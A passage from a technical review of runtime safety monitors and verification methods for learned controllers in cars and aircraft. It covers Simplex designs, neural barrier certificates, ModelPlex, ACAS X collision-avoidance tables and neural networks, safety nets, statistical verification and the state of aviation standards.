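On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. In that time, the laptop could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, or about 7 seconds for each of fifteen simulated one after another. Flying across the largest circle takes nearly two minutes, so checking plans of that length for fifteen aircraft would require parallel processing or faster code. If every check came too late, the aircraft would follow their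 initial plan of flying in circles forever, which would keep them safe but never get them across.

Checks that allow for uncertainty can also be fast if the equations are simple. For seven simulated ground robots with 28 state variables in total, the team used zonotopes to compute every position the robots could reach. This took about 1.5 milliseconds with uncertain sensor readings and 2 milliseconds with disturbances to the robots' motion. Unlike the F-16s, the robots followed linear equations.

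### Synergistic Simplex

Black-Box Simplex assumes that the decision module has the position of every object. In a car, learned software usually supplies these positions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a verified monitor may use such learned outputs.

Their starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a simple program uses lidar (laser ranging) to look for obstacles that the learned driving system has missed. The program does not try to identify objects. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

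$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program's settings. The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With deceleration $a$ and no delays, its speed limit is therefore

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2a\,(y-b)}{k}}$$

With illustrative values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, the program is certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre high from 80 metres away. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared could then travel at up to 33 metres per second. For an obstacle half a metre high, the distance falls to 30 metres and the speed limit to 20 metres per second.

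When the program finds an obstacle that the driving system has missed, the car makes an emergency stop. But the program has no information about where the lanes are, so the car may also stop for an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex gives the program the lane boundaries that the learned system has detected. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

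#### When safety survives

Whether the monitor may use a learned output depends on how that output is related to the learned obstacle detector.

- The monitor may use an output if neither it nor the detector depends on the other. Bansal and colleagues put lane detection in this group.
- It may not use an output that feeds into the detector, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor.
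- It may not use an output computed from the detector's results either, because this would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

The guarantee also assumes that lane detection is correct, the sensors work, and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Under these conditions, an error by the learned obstacle detector cannot cause a collision.

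The assumption about lane detection is the most debatable. Bansal and colleagues compare it to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. But if the learned system misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane, Perception Simplex can still stop the car, while Synergistic Simplex may wrongly place the obstacle in the next lane.

Their own formulas show the extra risk. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error causes dangerous driving directly, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. If both errors occur, the risk is

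| Design | Risk when both errors occur | Example with $f_1 = 0.1$, $f_2 = 0.9$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1 - f_1)$ | About 50% |

The example values are illustrative, but they show that the increase need not be small. How much it matters depends on how often both errors occur together. In the experiments, one end-to-end driving model produced both outputs from the same sensor data, so an unusual scene could well cause both errors at once, even if a diagram shows no link between the outputs.

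#### Performance gained

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the driving simulator CARLA. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design drove ten runs in each situation.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
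| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

This is a large performance gain, but the test was narrow. It took place in clear weather with no other traffic, and lane detection was assumed to be correct.

When the monitor rejects an action, it can also send the driving system the obstacle's position and request a new plan. This requires no extra trust, because the monitor checks the new plan too and brakes if it is unsafe. The driving model in CARLA couldn't accept such requests, so the team tested them in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car got past an obstacle in its lane and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

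### Checking a learned certificate within reach

Another approach is to let a neural network learn part of the safety proof and have the monitor check it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this with a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or more in every starting state. (Here a higher value means a safer state, unlike the risk score in the method of Cao, Wu and colleagues.) If the machine moves according to $\dot x = F(x)$, the certificate must satisfy

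$$\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(x) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes as the machine moves. At the boundary, where $B = 0$, the condition means that $B$ cannot be falling, so the machine cannot cross into the states where $B$ is negative.

The network can learn $B$ in any way, as long as someone checks this condition. Checking it everywhere before operation is often impractical, because a grid with 100 points per variable has a trillion points for six variables. Checking it only along the path the machine takes requires about 100 points.

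The monitor therefore checks only the region that the machine can soon reach. After each reading, it uses a model of the machine and known limits on the commands to compute a region containing every state the machine could reach within the lookahead time. If this region contains no unsafe state, the monitor needs to do nothing more. Otherwise, it checks the condition on the part of the certificate's boundary that lies within the region.

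The check is fast because the network uses ReLU units, each of which outputs either zero or its input. These units divide the state space into pieces on which $B$ is linear. The monitor can check a piece by solving a set of linear inequalities, then move on to its neighbours. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers the fail-safe response.

The warning must also arrive in time. If readings arrive every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the response takes $h$ seconds, the monitor must look ahead by $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds and finish every check within $\varepsilon$ seconds. The extra $2\varepsilon$ covers the time for one check and the wait for the next result. With ten readings a second and a 5-second response, the monitor must look 5.2 seconds ahead.

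Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control cycle of 100 milliseconds. For a certificate network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a full check before operation had not finished after two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The team gives no worst-case time, although every check must meet the timing condition. Checks may take longest near the boundary, where there are more pieces to examine.

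The monitor found a fault in the eight-layer certificate in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 164 of 323 with a 20-second lookahead. Many of these faults may have been in states that the satellite would never have entered, so a longer lookahead gives earlier warnings but causes more needless interventions. The method also takes the fail-safe response as given, so engineers still need to show that the response works from the states in which the monitor triggers it.

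### ModelPlex

All the designs above rely on a model of how the machine moves, and a proof about that model applies to the real machine only if the machine behaves like the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a proof about a bouncing ball, which would not make a car safer even if the file were renamed "car". ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, uses a safety proof to derive formulas that test whether the real machine still behaves like the model in the proof.

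Some of these formulas check commands before they take effect. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the example of a car whose position $p$ must stay above zero and whose controller sets a new velocity every $T$ seconds. The formula is

$$p^+ = p \;\wedge\; p + Tv^+ > 0 \;\wedge\; t^+ = 0$$

where a plus sign marks a value after the controller's decision, and $\wedge$ means "and". The decision itself must not change the position, the new velocity must not carry the car to zero before the next decision, and the timer must restart. If the car is 2 metres from zero and $T$ is half a second, the monitor accepts any speed towards zero below 4 metres per second. It needs no information about how the controller works, so the controller can be a neural network. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses monitors of this kind to restrict a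 learning agent, such as one that drives a train and must stop before a given point.

Other formulas check the motion afterwards. For the bouncing ball, Platzer gives a condition that includes

$$2g(x^+ - x) = v^2 - (v^+)^2$$

where $x$ is the height and $v$ the speed. This equation says that the ball loses no energy. A ball dropped from 1 metre should therefore leave the ground at 4.4 metres per second. A real ball that keeps 80% of its speed leaves at 3.5, so the monitor reports that the model is wrong. For a car, the same kind of check could reveal that the brakes are slowing it less than the proof assumes.

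#### Noisy sensors and slow drift

Sensor readings contain errors, so a test against an exact equation would fail constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore check whether any true values within the sensors' error limits could explain two successive readings. But the controller's commands must be safe for every true value that the readings allow.

Comparing only two readings at a time can miss a slow drift. Suppose another aircraft should be flying at constant speed, the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 units, and successive readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Each consecutive pair is plausible, because two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the third puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, so no constant speed fits both. The improved monitor detects this by keeping running limits on the true value instead of starting over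 with each reading.

ModelPlex does most of its work before operation. During operation, the monitor only evaluates a formula, though the formula can be long. With sensor error included, the formula has 169 operators for a simple flight example and 10,980 for a ground robot. The formulas also assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide. A companion tool, VeriPhy, translates them into machine code and proves each step of the translation correct.

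#### What a warning can still prevent

The monitor can replace a bad command before it takes effect, so the original safety proof still holds, but it can detect unexpected motion only after the motion has begun. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would keep the system safe if it acted at the start of the deviation, but the deviation has already started by the time it appears in the sensor readings. For example, if a proof assumes that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, the monitor can report a violation once the pedestrian steps off, but the car may already be too close to stop.

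### What happens when the learned part is wrong

The table compares the four designs, assuming that everything in the second column is correct except where the last column says otherwise.

| Design | What it trusts | What it computes in operation | Effect of an arbitrarily wrong learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Simplex | Model of motion, state estimate, decision module, initial plan | A simulation or reachable set for each new plan | A bad command or plan is harmless; a forecast that leaves out another driver's real behaviour can make a checked plan unsafe |
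| Synergistic Simplex | Lidar program, sensors, brakes, lane detection | Obstacle positions relative to the lanes | The car still brakes for a missed obstacle, but may ignore it if the lanes are wrong |
| Certificate checking | Model of motion, command limits, fail-safe response | The reachable region and the certificate's condition within it | A faulty certificate triggers a warning |
| ModelPlex | The proof, sensor error limits, fallback controller | An arithmetic formula on commands and readings | The monitor replaces a bad command; it detects a wrong assumption about motion only afterwards |

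None of these designs verifies a learned forecast of what another driver will do. Engineers can still use one safely by letting it trigger the response earlier than a verified trigger would, but never later. If $h_v$ is the verified safety margin and $\hat h$ the learned estimate, the monitor acts when

$$\min\{h_v,\ \hat h\} < 0$$

Even an arbitrarily wrong forecast then cannot block an alarm that the verified trigger would have raised. It can still cause false alarms, which are tolerable only if the response is safe to start at any time, and an emergency stop may not be safe in dense traffic.

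This rule cannot reduce the verified trigger's false alarms, such as braking for every car that drives alongside. Preventing them would require letting the learned forecast hold back the response, as lane detection does in Synergistic Simplex, but a wrong forecast could then cause a crash.

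## How do these demands differ from verification before deployment?

A collision avoidance system in flight has about a second to assess an encounter with another aircraft. Before the system enters service, its engineers can use days of computing time to verify it, but the verification has to cover every encounter the system might have.

| | Monitoring in operation | Verification before deployment |
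|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One current state, measured with some error | A whole region of possible states |
| Horizon | Short, but long enough for the response | Long or unbounded |
| Time for an answer | Milliseconds, or a second at most | Hours or days |
| Conditions | Live | Assumed |
| Cost of a false alarm | A needless manoeuvre | An engineer's time |
| What "unknown" leads to | The backup response, or reliance on an earlier forecast | More computation, a redesign or a narrower operating range |

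A monitor checks again a moment later, so each forecast can have a short horizon as long as it covers the whole response. Verification before deployment has no later check to rely on, so engineers try to prove that the system will stay safe for all time, whichever permitted state it starts in.

The monitor has live measurements. If the other aircraft is flying at 250 knots, the monitor only has to consider speeds close to that. Engineers verifying the system before deployment have to assume limits on speeds, sensor errors and pilots' reactions. Wide limits can make a proof impossible, while narrow ones leave out situations that will occur in service.

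A false alarm from a verification tool wastes some of an engineer's time, but a false alarm from a monitor in flight makes an aircraft climb or turn for no reason. When a verification tool reaches no answer, engineers can run it for longer, change the design or forbid the conditions they could not verify. A monitor that reaches no answer still has to respond immediately, because the aircraft keeps moving.

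### The ACAS X decision tables

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend if a collision is close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths at constant velocity. If the paths come too close, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then issues the weakest instruction that gives enough separation.

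Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions. But it gives many nuisance alerts in dense traffic, and its rules interact, which makes them hard to change.

Its designated successor, ACAS X, replaces most of those rules with a table. For the version that issues vertical instructions, each entry describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous instruction. The table gives a value to every possible instruction in every such state. Engineers compute these values in advance from

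$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $T$ is the probability that instruction $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ a moment later, allowing for random manoeuvres and pilots who respond slowly. $R$ is a penalty, large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. The computation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards in time.

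In flight, ACAS X's sensors do not give the exact state, so the system averages the values over the states consistent with their readings, weighted by probability, and picks the instruction with the highest average. This takes very little computation because the slow forecasting is already in the table. The table also captures some subtle results, such as that it can be best to wait when the other aircraft is far off and at nearly the same altitude, until it is clear which of the two will be higher.

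The ACAS X table comes from optimising over a model of how aircraft behave, and contains no neural network. The published standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives the logic as program code and a table, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued the order that manufacturers follow to get equipment approved. Katz and colleagues mention neural networks only as a way researchers have explored to compress the table. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) write in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that a set of deep networks compresses the ACAS X policy, but they are describing research prototypes. There is no public evidence that any fielded version uses a neural network.

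### Models that suit only one of the tasks

To test ACAS X, engineers needed millions of realistic encounters. They fitted a probabilistic model to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, and drew simulated encounters from it. This learned model is adequate for testing if the simulated aircraft turn, climb and speed up as often as real ones do, but it would be a poor monitor. If half of all pilots in some situation turn left and half turn right, the model can reproduce those proportions perfectly without indicating which way the pilot ahead will turn.

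The constant-velocity forecast in TCAS is tolerable in flight because TCAS keeps replacing it with a new one. It would be almost useless as a model for verification, because simulated aircraft that never manoeuvre would not expose the failures that manoeuvres cause.

### Why early proofs took so long

Certified aircraft computers have little memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that even a heavily reduced horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, exceeds 2 gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the reduced table, one for each combination of previous instruction and time until loss of vertical separation. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

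A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives an output for every point between them, so no number of simulated encounters can rule out a bad instruction. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could prove properties of these networks for whole regions of inputs. One such property is that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

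Each network contains 300 ReLU units, and its equations are linear only once Reluplex, the verification tool, has settled which units output zero. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by solving the linear part first and then repairing any units whose inputs and outputs are inconsistent. It considers both cases for a unit only after repairing it five times. Considering both cases for about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

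Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, writes that some of these properties took more than 100 hours to verify, which rules out running such a tool in flight. The conclusion is right, but the figure is a total for many networks. The longest total in *Reluplex*, about 110 hours, is the sum of the proofs of one property for 41 networks, an average of 2.7 hours each. Four more networks ran out of time on that property. The longest successful proof for a single network took 50 hours.

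The same tests show that a false alarm does little harm before deployment. One property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated instruction when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers investigated and judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous instruction.

Before operation, Xiang's own method does the difficult work of building two networks that give a lower and an upper bound on the original network's output. It builds them by splitting the original network's weights into positive and negative ones. In operation, a monitor combines these bounds with a model of the machine and uses each new measurement to correct them. The monitor only has to evaluate formulas, but it bounds the machine's present state and does not forecast its future.

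### What closed-loop analysis adds

A proof that a network advises a right turn does not show that the turn will prevent a collision, or that the network will give sensible advice one second later. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "sanity checks". Their closed-loop analysis includes the motion of the aircraft:

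1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find every instruction the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. Compute every cell the aircraft could reach within the next second under those instructions.
4. Repeat until a near mid-air collision becomes reachable, or until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set of reachable states stops changing and includes no collision, the system is safe from then on. For a network that gives vertical instructions, this happened 29 seconds after the aircraft could first lose horizontal separation.

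These were simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. Verifying the vertical system took 52.5 million queries to the verification tool ReluVal and 5.54 hours of processor time. The horizontal system took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours. The average query therefore took well under a millisecond, compared with hours for many of the proofs in *Reluplex*. These times are not directly comparable, because the later networks had only 125 hidden units and each query covered a tiny cell. Tools had become faster, but engineers were also dividing the problem into far more pieces, each much easier to verify. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which no tool could yet both settle every case and handle large networks.

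The proofs also turned out to be sensitive to what Julian and Kochenderfer assumed.

| System | Change in assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s² | Proved safe, by a margin of 1 foot |
| Vertical | The same, by up to 6 ft/s² | Not proved |
| Vertical | Pilot reacts up to 3 seconds late | Not proved until the system blocked repeated reversals |
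| Horizontal | Other aircraft flies as fast as one's own | Not proved |
| Horizontal | Position is wrong by up to 5% of the distance | Not proved, with about 100 times the computation |

A case that was not proved safe may still be safe, because the analysis includes some states that the real aircraft could not reach. But the case of a pilot who responds late exposed a real design problem. The network told the pilot to descend while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb, and once the aircraft had passed the other one's altitude, the network reversed its advice. This could continue until the two aircraft collided.

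The proofs cover much narrower conditions than the tables were designed for. When computing the vertical table, the designers let the other aircraft accelerate up or down at up to an eighth of g, but the proof assumes that it flies level. The conditions differ because the table weights a collision by its probability, while a proof fails if a collision is possible at all. In the horizontal case, the proof for the original networks held only if the other aircraft hardly turned. Retraining the networks to give earlier warnings extended the proof to turns of 0.2 degrees per second, which is only 12 degrees per minute, but also made alerts more frequent.

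### Safety nets

A safety net pairs a network with a table of the inputs for which the network gives the wrong answer. Christensen and colleagues built one for each of the two open-source systems. After training the networks, they compared each one with the original table at every grid point and stored the table's instruction wherever they disagreed. In operation, the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored instruction if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combined system always agrees with the original table at the grid points, however poor the network is.

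| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so speed is not a problem. However, the reported times are averages, and an aircraft computer would be slower.

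Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB ACAS X would need, but their two systems are much smaller than ACAS X, so the comparison makes the memory savings look more impressive than they are. The horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A plain list storing the best instruction at each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net. The team estimates that a more compact format would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. At full scale, each part of the ACAS Xu table would have over a billion states, and nobody has shown how large a safety net would be for a table that size.

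Storing only the best instruction also discards the values of the others, so a safety net of this kind could not handle several nearby aircraft the way ACAS X does. ACAS X uses those values to choose the instruction whose worst result across all the aircraft is best.

The guarantee holds at the grid points and depends everywhere else on rounding to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the calculated position of an aircraft 20,000 feet away by almost 1,600 feet sideways. The original tables interpolate between grid points instead. An earlier safety net, which Damour and colleagues described in 2021, used verification tools to check whole boxes between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to loss of separation.

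The design is still a sound way to use a network. Engineers find all the network's errors on the grid before deployment, when they have time, and the aircraft only has to do a quick lookup. This works because a table already contains the correct answers. No such table exists for what a driver or pilot will do next, so a safety net cannot correct a learned forecast of another person's behaviour.

### Learned surrogates in statistical verification

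When a proof is infeasible, engineers can use statistical verification, which estimates how often the system fails by simulating it many times. This takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. Katz and colleagues note that if the chance of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, a reliable estimate requires billions of simulated encounters.

One remedy is to simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If encounter $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

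$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure in an encounter that the engineers made 1,000 times as common counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Another is to train a surrogate, a fast model that imitates a slow simulator. Engineers can run the surrogate on a very large number $N$ of scenarios, then run the full simulator on a smaller sample of $n$ to correct it:

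$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F(x_i) - G(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose a surrogate for the full simulator predicts failure in 1% of a million scenarios. Checked against 10,000 full simulations, it misses 8 failures and predicts 3 that do not happen. Correcting for the net 5 missed failures raises the estimated failure rate to 1.05%, with a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points. The 10,000 full simulations alone would give a standard error of 0.10 points, so reaching 0.035 without the surrogate would take more than eight times as many full simulations.

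As a monitor, the same surrogate would miss 8 of the roughly 105 dangerous cases in that sample, or nearly 8%. Before deployment, engineers can correct for such misses because they need only the overall rate and can rerun any scenario in the full simulator. In flight, the monitor has to assess a single encounter, and there is no time to check its prediction against the simulator.

Surrogates can also guide a search for failures. Baheri and colleagues propose a method that decides at each step which scenario to try next and whether to use a fast, crude simulator or a slow, realistic one. A false prediction of failure wastes one slow simulation. More seriously, the surrogate can steer the search away from a real failure, so a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence of safety. There is also little evidence for the proposal. A related method found more failures with fewer slow simulations,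 but only in a preliminary test on a simple grid world.

None of these methods corrects errors in the full simulator. To correct such errors, the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters and updated their simulations with the results. They then flew the system in normal traffic across the United States for nine months and found that its traffic alerts and tracking needed further changes.

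### What engineers must show about the monitor itself

Before deployment, engineers need an upper limit on the monitor's delay, including its worst-case execution time, and must use that limit in the safety proof. In Julian and Kochenderfer's vertical system, a three-second delay invalidated a proof that held for a prompt response.

The same example shows why the switching logic needs its own analysis. Either climbing or descending would have avoided the other aircraft, but alternating between them did not. Engineers therefore have to check the whole sequence of decisions, including how long an alarm lasts, when the primary controller gets control back, and whether the monitor can change its response halfway through.

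The backup controller has to work from every state in which the monitor may activate it. With TCAS and ACAS Xa, the response depends on the pilot following instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed air traffic control instead of a conflicting TCAS instruction. Pilots' procedures now give the collision avoidance system priority over air traffic control, and the safety argument depends on those procedures as much as on the software.

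Finally, engineers must state the operating range where this evidence applies, and the system must detect when it leaves that range. A proof for aircraft flying at 118 knots does not cover aircraft flying at 300 knots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes writing down each learned component's assumptions about sensor quality, delay and surroundings in a form that software can check. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on a guess. ModelPlex similarly checks the assumptions of a proof at runtime.

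Engineers can also do some of the monitor's calculations before deployment. Baheri and colleagues propose computing at this stage how far a drone could travel in 5 to 20 seconds from each range of speeds and accelerations. In flight, the monitor looks up the result and adds it to the drone's position. Their design covers only fixed obstacles and other aircraft whose movements the operator controls.

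### The state of the standards

ASTM F3269 is the industry standard that deals most directly with runtime assurance. ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It covers the monitor and the fallback, not the verification of a learned model. It is unclear whether ASTM has revised it since.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance on machine learning but has not yet turned it into detailed rules. The second issue of its concept paper, from April 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In it, EASA asks developers to put a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA also acknowledges that the usual statistical bounds are too loose for large networks. They argue that a safety net meets this requirement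 because it leaves no errors on the grid, though this holds only for points on the grid.

EASA has since released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and a higher level of automation. It was still a proposal when EASA (2026) presented it to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal that AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the agency's first on AI. That proposal sets out a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards these area-specific requirements.

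The joint standard on machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, as the first international standard of its kind. The committee began work in 2019 and put a draft out for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Reports on example uses and on reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

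Until these documents are final, developers have to agree with the certifying authority on what evidence is enough. Christensen and colleagues report that existing processes have worked for a few learned systems up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of software criticality, but are insufficient for the two levels above it. The highest, level A, covers software whose failure could cause a crash.
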